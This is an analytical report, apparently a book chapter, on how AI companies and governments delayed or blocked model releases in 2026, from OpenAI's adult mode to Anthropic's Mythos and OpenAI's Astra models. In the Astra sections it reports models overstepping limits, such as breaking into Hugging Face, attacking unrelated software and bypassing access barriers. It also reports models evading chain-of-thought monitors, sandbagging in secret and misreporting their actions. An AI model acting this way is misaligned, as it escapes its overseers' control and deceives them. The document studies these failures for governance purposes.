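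Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president in charge of product policy, was one of the people inside OpenAI who opposed the adult mode, and she told colleagues so. Her team wrote the rules and safeguards for using the company's products. She also believed that OpenAI's protections against child exploitation were too weak and that it could not adequately keep adult content away from teenagers, according to Landymore, in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*.

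OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. The Journal first reported the dismissal in February. OpenAI had told her that the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, according to The Currency, which carried the opening of the Journal's report. She called the allegation "absolutely false". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* quotes OpenAI as saying that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure "was not related to any issue she raised while working at the company".

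The order of events is consistent with retaliation but does not establish it. The complaint could be unrelated to Beiermeister's opposition to the product, and the press accounts do not describe the alleged discrimination in enough detail for an outsider to judge. Landymore suggests a link between the complaint and a mentoring programme for women that Beiermeister had started, but offers no evidence of one.

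OpenAI's council of eight experts on wellbeing and AI also objected. The company had introduced the council just hours before Altman announced the adult mode. In January its members unanimously warned that users could become emotionally dependent on an erotic chatbot and that minors would find a way to use it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. One said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", referring to users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT. OpenAI had already told the council that it would go ahead despite their concerns. The council could at most give advice, and OpenAI seems to have heard it only after making the decision.

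Employees also warned of compulsive use, users seeking ever more extreme material, and chatbots replacing real relationships. Some asked how this served OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity.

The feature also had serious technical problems. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages from their behaviour, but at one point its system mistook minors for adults about 12 percent of the time. The Decoder puts weekly users under 18 at about 100 million, so that error rate could have let in around 12 million of them. Engineers also struggled to get models to produce erotica without illegal scenarios. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting, says that training on sexual material led to outputs involving incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out.

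OpenAI moved the launch from December to the first quarter of 2026, and in early March postponed it again without a new date. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, a spokesperson said the company still believed in the idea but wanted to concentrate on work that was "a higher priority for more users", such as making ChatGPT more intelligent. The Decoder reports that internal concerns and technical difficulties also contributed to the delay. Later that month OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely, saying it would first do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date in September.

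OpenAI missed dates it had announced, but the objectors may not have caused the first delay. The age checks and filters would probably not have been ready in December even if everyone at the company had liked the idea. That delay was still partly a safety matter, because Altman had made keeping minors out a condition from the start. Objections from staff and advisers could have mattered more in March, when OpenAI gave up on setting a date instead of giving its engineers another few months.

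Investors also objected. Some asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", and The Next Web suggests that their objection may have been decisive. OpenAI was also cutting back on side projects, and announced the closure of its video app, Sora, in the same week. It had continued with the plan after its advisers unanimously opposed it in January, which favours the commercial explanation. The company was raising money and needed its investors, who could invest elsewhere. None of the published accounts mentions an employee who threatened to resign over the plan.

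Internal protest seems to have contributed to the block on this feature, though nobody outside the company can measure how much. The case led to no known change in who must approve such a feature. It hurt OpenAI's public image when the company already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. The Journal's February report also appeared before the launch, when it could still add to the pressure. By contrast, The Washington Post's sources described the rushed tests of GPT-4o only after the model had been out for two months, and they got only a promise of more time for testing in future.

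### What protest costs

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) finds that between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers in its sample suffered retaliation. Fear of retaliation discouraged reporting in more than 40 percent of the cases. The 30 cases are not a random sample, and people whose employers quietly fixed the problem are unlikely to be included. But staff deciding whether to speak out also hear mostly about well-known cases like these.

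A former xAI engineer sued the company in June 2026, alleging that it fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about the safety and bias of its chatbot, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. The lawsuit gives only his side, but a dismissal can frighten colleagues whether or not the objection caused it, because they usually can't check the company's explanation. OpenAI's safety framework refers employees to a policy on raising concerns, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it guarantees neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation.

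Equity can keep employees quiet without any threat from management. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues that employees may censor themselves when everyone at the company benefits from a launch or a rise in the company's value. An engineer who reports a fault a week before launch may cost every colleague money. Confidentiality agreements add to the problem, since employees may not know what they can safely tell an outside reviewer.

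Resigning avoids some of these problems but creates another, because the people most willing to resign over safety are often the ones a safety team most needs. Kokotajlo warned that those who stay tend to judge what is reasonable by the views of the majority around them. A wave of resignations may therefore reduce resistance to the next launch.

Safety researchers who resign can still promote caution at another company. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, both joined Anthropic, where they could influence a competitor's models but could no longer ask for another week of tests at OpenAI. Such moves may be good for safety overall, and the risk of strengthening a rival gives OpenAI another reason to keep such people happy.

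## Models withheld over hacking ability, April to July 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. Eleven weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, at the request of the US government. Both models were unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Each company said its safety framework did not require it to hold the model back.

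### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic saw early signs in training that a model would be very capable. As a first precaution, it spent 24 hours checking the model's alignment before letting staff use it widely, to get some assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. It had not done this with any earlier model. Staff began using an early version on 24 February. Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause the same day, though the timing may be a coincidence.

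Further testing showed a large jump in hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview found thousands of *zero-day vulnerabilities*, flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

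Attackers can use such flaws until defenders learn of them and fix them. Anthropic therefore gave the model, for cybersecurity use only, to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It called the programme Project Glasswing and promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic said it did not plan to make this version, Mythos Preview, generally available, which amounts to blocking its general release.

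### A decision the framework did not require

Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Its assessment under that policy covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and the automation of research, but not hacking, which had its own chapter. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low, and thought the risk from novel biological weapons would stay low even if everyone had access to the model.

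It is less clear who made the decision. Anthropic's experts write up their findings, collect comments from colleagues and pass the material to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who determines how a new model affects the company's latest Risk Report. That determination covers the level of risk, not who should get access. In its account of the release decision, Anthropic writes only that "we decided" to limit the model to a small number of partners. It cites the safety team's tests as the reason, but the team may have recommended the restriction, or executives may have thought of it themselves after seeing the results.

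People outside the company disagreed about the footnote. In *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant took it to mean that the policy had failed to control the release. Another replied that Anthropic might only have meant that the danger was limited to certain threats and did not come from an excessively powerful general intelligence. On either reading, Anthropic could have released the model to everyone without breaking its policy. A security researcher who wants to hold back a later model can cite Mythos Preview as a precedent, which is easier to set aside than a rule.

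One rule in Anthropic's framework did apply. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. It published this discussion on 7 April, after many partners had used the model for several weeks. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that this was too late. The complaint depends on whether giving a model to partners counts as releasing it. If it does, Anthropic bypassed its own rule during the launch that made it look most careful.

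### Publicity or precaution

Some sceptics thought the announcement was good advertising for Anthropic. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the AI critic Gary Marcus quoted a friend in cybersecurity who said it "smells overhyped", because Anthropic was describing a powerful model that nobody else could evaluate. In Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, called it "a PR success, if nothing else" and said a large fraction of his colleagues saw the model as roughly what they had expected. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, noted that predicting disaster rarely hurts an organisation commercially.

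Anthropic had a good reason to withhold most of its evidence, since 99 percent of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched and describing them fully would have helped attackers. But it published *cryptographic hashes* of many of its findings. A hash is a short code computed from a document. Once the document is public, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed. The hashes will let outsiders check that Anthropic knew of a particular flaw in April, but not how serious the flaw was or how much help the model had in finding it.

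The best independent evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with early access to Mythos Preview. The model succeeded at the institute's expert-level hacking tasks 73 percent of the time, and no model could complete those tasks before April 2025. But the targets had almost no defences, and Martin compared the result to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. The tests show that the ability was real, though they are much weaker evidence that the model could break into a well-defended network.

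Others with no stake in Glasswing thought the caution made sense. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, wrote that the large number of vulnerabilities to come might warrant a huge investment of time and money. *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, an analysis in the business newsletter Stratechery, also accepted that the cautious rollout was justified.

The publicity explanation doesn't rule out a sincere precaution, any more than it did with GPT-2. Glasswing introduced Anthropic's best model to some of the world's largest companies, which would have to pay once their credits ran out. But Anthropic also gave up sales to everyone else while its rivals caught up. By 5 May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's capabilities, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). A sceptic could conclude that Mythos Preview had never been so exceptional. Anthropic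 could answer that its partners had used the intervening month to fix flaws. It would be hard to prove either side right, because a fixed flaw can no longer cause the disaster that would have shown it was dangerous.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In April Anthropic said it needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous answers before it could offer a model of this class to everyone. It planned to try them first on a less risky Opus model. Meanwhile it widened Glasswing to around 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, 9to5Mac (2026) reported on 2 June. White House officials had opposed an earlier plan for wider access, partly over security, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by TechYes.

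On 9 June Anthropic launched its most capable model yet in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for trusted partners. Both versions used the same model. In Fable, classifiers screened for risky requests about subjects such as hacking and biology and sent them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, according to the technology site VKTR. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with this launch.

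Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives more detail on the safeguards. The company kept customers' data for 30 days so that staff could study attacks, although this had "real costs" with customers. Its own staff, private testers and the American and British governments spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, but none found a *universal jailbreak*, a single method of getting a model to help with a wide range of forbidden tasks.

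Anthropic had stated a condition in public and launched nine weeks later with safeguards of the kind it had described. This is better evidence of a safety delay than most companies provide, but it is incomplete, because Anthropic did not say in April how good the safeguards had to be and decided for itself when they were good enough. GPT-5.5 had also changed the commercial situation in the meantime.

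The general release lasted three days. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. The company shut both down for everyone to be sure of complying. The government's letter gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, but said the technique had revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

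The department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic said government testers had found both the new and the earlier safeguards "extraordinarily strong", according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US lifts export curbs*. If the testers did think that of the earlier safeguards, the case for suspending the model looks weak, although Anthropic chose which of their words to quote.

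### A review without the power to refuse

The testers worked at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. By May every major American developer had agreed to let CAISI test models before release, and it had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. Companies sometimes supplied versions with weaker safeguards to let CAISI see what the underlying model could do.

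Mythos Preview prompted the White House to consider going further. Some officials likened their plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves American medicines. President Trump signed a milder order on 2 June. Under the order, a developer and the government discuss whether a model's hacking abilities are advanced enough to make it a "covered frontier model". If they are, the developer can give officials up to 30 days of access before releasing the model to other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

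Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* quotes a provision stating that nothing in the order authorises mandatory "licensing, preclearance" or permits. On paper, officials can test a model and raise objections, but the company decides whether to launch it. Their role resembles that of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), except that the government has other powers it can use against a company that ignores it, as Anthropic discovered ten days after the order.

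Agencies had until August to set up the process. Early that month they briefed some companies on a framework, but developers still did not know how long a review would take or who would examine their models, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

### GPT-5.6 and its 20 customers

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 while officials were still designing the process. It had been showing them the model for a month and expected it might have to stagger the release. It did not expect the government to approve customers one by one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

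Two White House offices, responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to release its next model first to a small group of government-approved partners. A source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. On 24 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, spoke to Sam Altman. According to Axios, Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* cites sources who describe a blunter warning not to release the model publicly without prior approval.

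OpenAI agreed, and opened the limited preview on 26 June. It sent officials the names of prospective customers and received feedback on them (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). CAISI then ran more tests, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The general release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

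The changes OpenAI made in that time are much harder to establish. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes Altman as saying the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, but does not list them. Nextgov's *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not answer when asked whether it had altered the models. Some of the changes may have loosened the safeguards, since OpenAI had said it would use the preview to reduce unnecessary refusals.

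When a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That accurately describes the order, but OpenAI received the request less than two weeks after the government had forced its main rival's best models off the market, so refusing would have been a considerable risk. Roytburg and Nolan reported that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, argued that the country had had an "informal" licensing regime, with no consistent rules, since Mythos.

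Anthropic also objected to the lack of rules. In its June statement, it said the government should be able to block unsafe launches, but through a transparent process set out in law. Under such a process, a company would know what it had to prove and could challenge a refusal. Under the arrangement for GPT-5.6, outsiders could not tell which of the government's concerns OpenAI had resolved.

### Who held the models back

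*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons for OpenAI's staggered launch. The company wrote that it was starting with a small group at the government's request and that it did not want this to become the "long-term default". It also cited the limits of its own testing. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three versions, had found flaws in the browsers Chromium and Firefox but had not produced a complete working attack without help, so it fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold. OpenAI added that such tests could not capture every possible use, and that this uncertainty was part of why it had chosen stronger safeguards and a phased release.

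OpenAI had also planned two more weeks of attacks by human testers before general release, according to Roytburg and Nolan, so the 13-day preview fits the safety team's timetable about as well as the government's. OpenAI has not published the release date it originally planned. Without the government's request, it might have launched to everyone on 26 June and continued testing afterwards, or run a similar preview with more customers. The government clearly caused the restriction to about 20 approved companies, but some of the delay might have happened anyway.

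A shortage of computing power could be the commercial explanation for the limited release of Mythos Preview. Anthropic priced the model at $25 per million input tokens (the fragments of text a model reads) and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times what it later charged for Fable. A high price may mean that a model is expensive to run. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic also limited how much of their weekly allowance many subscribers could spend on it. If the company could not have served everyone in April, a launch to some 50 organisations would have suited it whatever the hacking tests had found. Anthropic did not mention capacity in its April announcement, and prices and usage limits are only indirect evidence of a shortage. An internal estimate of the computing power available for a general release in April would be much stronger evidence, especially if it predated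 the tests.

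## Astra delayed and GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled at OpenAI, July to November 2026

In July 2026, the month OpenAI made GPT-5.6 available to everyone, AI agents in one of its hacking tests broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company found out a week later. The agents involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. Astra, the company's next flagship model, was not involved, but the break-in led to pauses that delayed it. By the end of September, OpenAI had also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the version due to follow it.

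### Training stops, then slows

OpenAI halted some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of Astra's training. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted a large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

As part of the test procedure, the agents had been working without the safeguards that OpenAI puts in its products, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. OpenAI's later tests suggested that those safeguards would have prevented the break-in. If so, the fault lay in how the company ran its research, and OpenAI could have argued for keeping its launch plans, but it slowed down Astra anyway.

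The public first heard about this in early August, when Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". On 7 August OpenAI told Axios that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical hacking ability. It said it would test the model more, slow its development until the right safeguards were in place, and pause any internal work on it that fell short of new security requirements. A White House official said OpenAI had volunteered its plans to delay the release.

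OpenAI slowed Astra's development instead of stopping it entirely. That may not have broken the framework's rule on halting development at the Critical threshold, because in August the company had not yet concluded that Astra had reached that threshold.

OpenAI said it would eventually release the model, so this was a delay rather than a block. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said it might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of hacking concerns. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview for the same reason in April, but had not announced that it was slowing the model's development.

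On 18 August OpenAI said it was pausing some model work. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the company had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". He told a newsletter that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Four days earlier, Anthropic had said it needed no such pause if it followed the safeguards in its report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

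Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, welcomed the pause. She argued that companies need to give themselves "enough time" to meet a reasonable standard, rather than a fixed waiting period. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior people had recently gone, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Freedman's theory would make the pause a rare case in which the prospect of resignations delayed a model. But he works outside OpenAI, and the departures alone do not show that executives slowed down to keep the remaining staff.

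### The Critical rating

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. A model meets the threshold if it can find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It also meets it if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

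To test this, OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find a way to break into the browser. Human experts monitored the test for safety but could not offer Astra ideas. After 29 hours the model had a working attack, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra adapted the attack to the public release in another 12 hours. It also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system in under 12 hours.

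Other results were less clear. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI warned that the model had probably seen some of those flaws in training. On flaws published after its training data ended, Astra succeeded 31.5 percent of the time. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have cited the last result to argue for a lower rating, but it chose the rating with stricter requirements, as it had with ChatGPT agent in 2025.

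Those requirements covered both criminals who might misuse Astra and harm that Astra might do without anyone asking. To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained the model to resist attempts to trick it. Astra refused 91.5 percent of disguised hacking requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison probably exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI had used other AI systems to write requests that would get past its earlier models. But half of the requests came from an attacking system that was not used in Astra's training, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise that system's attacks. Four private companies tried to break the full set of safeguards, and none found a method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak.

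To deal with unprompted harm, OpenAI added a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. OpenAI warned that the monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

### The launch on 3 September

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to business customers in Daybreak, its cyber defence programme, and planned to offer it to paying ChatGPT subscribers later. Fortune (2026) reported that Daybreak customers could use the model for common defensive tasks but not to develop attacks. A small group of testers, including the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, had access to its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI would not name the companies.

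With its ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to write a demonstration attack, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is dangerous. The more permissive version for vetted defenders completed 92 percent. Forlini notes that OpenAI regarded defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, so the restriction limited a feature the company badly wanted to sell.

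A spokesperson told reporters that Astra was late by "a certain number of weeks because everything was paused after Hugging Face", and because OpenAI had then taken extra time over safety. OpenAI gave safety reasons for both delaying and changing the launch. The evidence for this safety delay is stronger than for most, because OpenAI announced it nearly four weeks before the launch instead of explaining it afterwards. The exact length of the delay is still unknown.

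It is less clear how much of the delay came from safety staff objecting to the launch. The two-week pause followed a security breach that would have alarmed any executive, so a safety team did not need much power to secure it. The August decision is better evidence of the team's influence, because it was based on test results that OpenAI could have interpreted differently.

According to OpenAI's system card, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) made a recommendation informed by a confidential report on the safeguards, and the company's leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient for launch. This account does not mention the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the board committee that can halt a release, so it does not show whether the directors cleared Astra or what they asked for if they did.

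No government had to approve the launch. American officials had examined Astra in a voluntary review, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said they had not asked for any changes. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) points out that this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the launch did not need their approval. In August, the European Commission had gained the power to evaluate models, but only once they were on the market.

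### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

A model like Astra works through a problem in writing, called a *chain of thought*, before it acts. Monitors check this text for signs that the model is planning something it should not do. OpenAI reported at launch that this monitoring worked less well on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra often wrote less and left out the incriminating parts.

Astra could also control its written reasoning. When OpenAI told models to follow an odd rule in their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters, Astra succeeded 61 percent of the time in passages of around 1,000 tokens, compared with 16 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar difference. It also estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol could solve ones that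 would take under four.

These abilities could undermine the tests that a launch decision depends on. OpenAI instructed GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11 percent of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform in secret. A model that did this could score below a capability threshold, and the safety team would then have no test result on which to base an objection.

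OpenAI launched Astra anyway, with some justification. The worst results came from tests in which researchers had told the model to evade its monitors. Monitors that could also see Astra's actions did much better, and in one sabotage test the most sensitive one caught almost everything. Astra also behaved better than its predecessor when nobody told it to misbehave. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, it drew 34 flags for serious misconduct, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In *GPT-6 Astra*, Gonzales (2026) says the controversy arose because a model can become better behaved and harder to supervise at the same time.

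Astra's good behaviour in tests is hard to interpret. Apollo Research, which had three days to test a nearly final version, found that the model's reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in half of the samples at its highest reasoning effort. Apollo therefore did not treat the low rate of misbehaviour in its tests as substantial evidence either way. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that seeing no failures in a test does not prove a model is reliable elsewhere.

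The AI Security Institute found plainly bad behaviour when it gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to be switched on by accident. In 60 of 499 attempts, Astra attacked outside software projects unrelated to the exercise. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, this fell to 2 in 500. In its fuller report on 28 September, the institute concluded that Astra did such things more often than earlier OpenAI models, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of Astra as its most aligned model to date. Astra often seemed to suspect that it was in a simulation, but Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's work on such tests, wrote that it had also attacked targets that it stated were real.

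OpenAI promised that it would "not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it found new ways to demonstrate alignment. This promise could become a condition for future launches, but OpenAI did not say what the limit was, so a researcher who thinks the next model has crossed it will first have to convince colleagues of what the limit is.

### GPT-6.1 Astra fails two tests

On the day the institute published its report, The Wall Street Journal revealed that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. OpenAI planned to use the model in both ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex.

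Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company cancelled the launch because the new model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). One tested whether the model stayed within the scope a user had authorised, and the other tested whether it told the truth about what it had done. The two faults are worse together, because a model that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its actions is hard to correct.

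GPT-6 Astra set a demanding standard for GPT-6.1. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra tried to get around barriers such as "access denied" messages in 19 percent of cases, compared with 64 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July. A model could therefore do worse than GPT-6 Astra and still behave better than Sol. Jain's remarks on deception suggest a more serious problem. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that she described GPT-6.1 as more prone to deception than "previous models", in Jackson's words. Without GPT-6.1's scores, outsiders cannot tell how far it fell short. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, said the information released so far did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

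Jain explained the decision, but OpenAI's framework assigned it to the chief executive or his designate. The framework's thresholds concern dangerous abilities rather than honesty, so they do not clearly cover these faults. The closest thing to a rule is OpenAI's promise, made after its sycophantic update in 2025, to let deception and other behavioural problems block a launch. The cancellation is what one would expect if OpenAI was keeping that promise.

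Jackson thinks the cancellation was unlikely to be a publicity stunt, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. The announcement also came a day before DevDay, OpenAI's conference for developers, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. However, GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, so OpenAI still had a new flagship to sell, and cancelling GPT-6.1 was a smaller sacrifice than cancelling GPT-6 would have been.

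The standard that stopped GPT-6.1 also seems to have applied only before launch. The institute published its findings that same day, and they also concerned a model exceeding its authority, but OpenAI did not withdraw GPT-6 Astra.

### Scrapped, delayed or replaced

News outlets disagreed about whether OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra or delayed it. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that the company had scrapped the release because the model did not meet its safety standards. CBS News wrote that OpenAI was holding off on the release. The Associated Press headline was *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

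OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but Jackson reports that the company planned to keep the same *base model*, the product of the first and largest stage of training, and build later versions of GPT-6 on it while working on the faults. OpenAI therefore scrapped a particular set of weights and delayed the next improvement to ChatGPT.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Given the company's stated plan, it probably has the same base model as GPT-6.1 and probably differs mainly in the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. OpenAI had about seven weeks between the two announcements to change that training.

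OpenAI blocked one version and delayed its product line by about two to seven weeks, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have come out. If the new version behaves better, this is close to an ideal outcome for a safety team, because the team stopped a faulty model and customers soon got a repaired one. But the short delay also limits how much we can learn from this case about the team's power. Executives may find it much easier to accept a refusal when they expect engineers to fix the problem within weeks.

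A launch does not prove that the faults are gone. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, warned in September that training a model to do better on the tests it failed does not necessarily fix the underlying problem. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* quotes him asking for evidence that any improvement "holds beyond those tests". For GPT-6.2, the most convincing evidence would be good results on tests of scope and honesty that OpenAI wrote after it finished training the model. OpenAI wrote two of its tests of GPT-6 Astra after it had finished training that model.

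### Safety staff join the research division

OpenAI had reorganised its safety staff that summer, before it cancelled GPT-6.1. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told employees in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Heidecke left, and Jain replaced him, at first as interim head. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

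Chen wrote that the change would give safety work an "earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". There is a good case for this, because a safety team that works with the researchers can change how they train a model, instead of first seeing it a week before launch, when the team can do little except object. The alignment tests that Astra had to pass before internal use also give testers a chance to stop a model long before anyone sets a launch date. But the company introduced those tests because of Astra's hacking ability, so they may not be a result of the merger.

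Critics replied that a safety team inside the research division has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. The merger did not change the formal rules for launches, but when Jain's team objects to one, she must now first persuade an executive who is also responsible for research and may have spent months trying to finish the model.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 is some evidence against the critics, because it happened under the new structure and for reasons that came from Jain's field. But the critics worry about cases where research leaders want to launch a model and safety staff do not, and nothing public suggests that the two groups disagreed about GPT-6.1. If Glaese and Chen also thought the model was not good enough, the safety team did not need independence to get it cancelled.

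### Who should make the decision

Jackson praised OpenAI for cancelling GPT-6.1 but found it "incredibly worrying" that the choice was OpenAI's to make. He argued that the company had repeatedly failed to contain its own models, and after its agents got into Australian government medical data, it seems not to have told officials for weeks. His other concerns would apply to any developer, since having the best model on the market is worth a great deal of money, and when one company holds back, its competitors have a reason to press ahead. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

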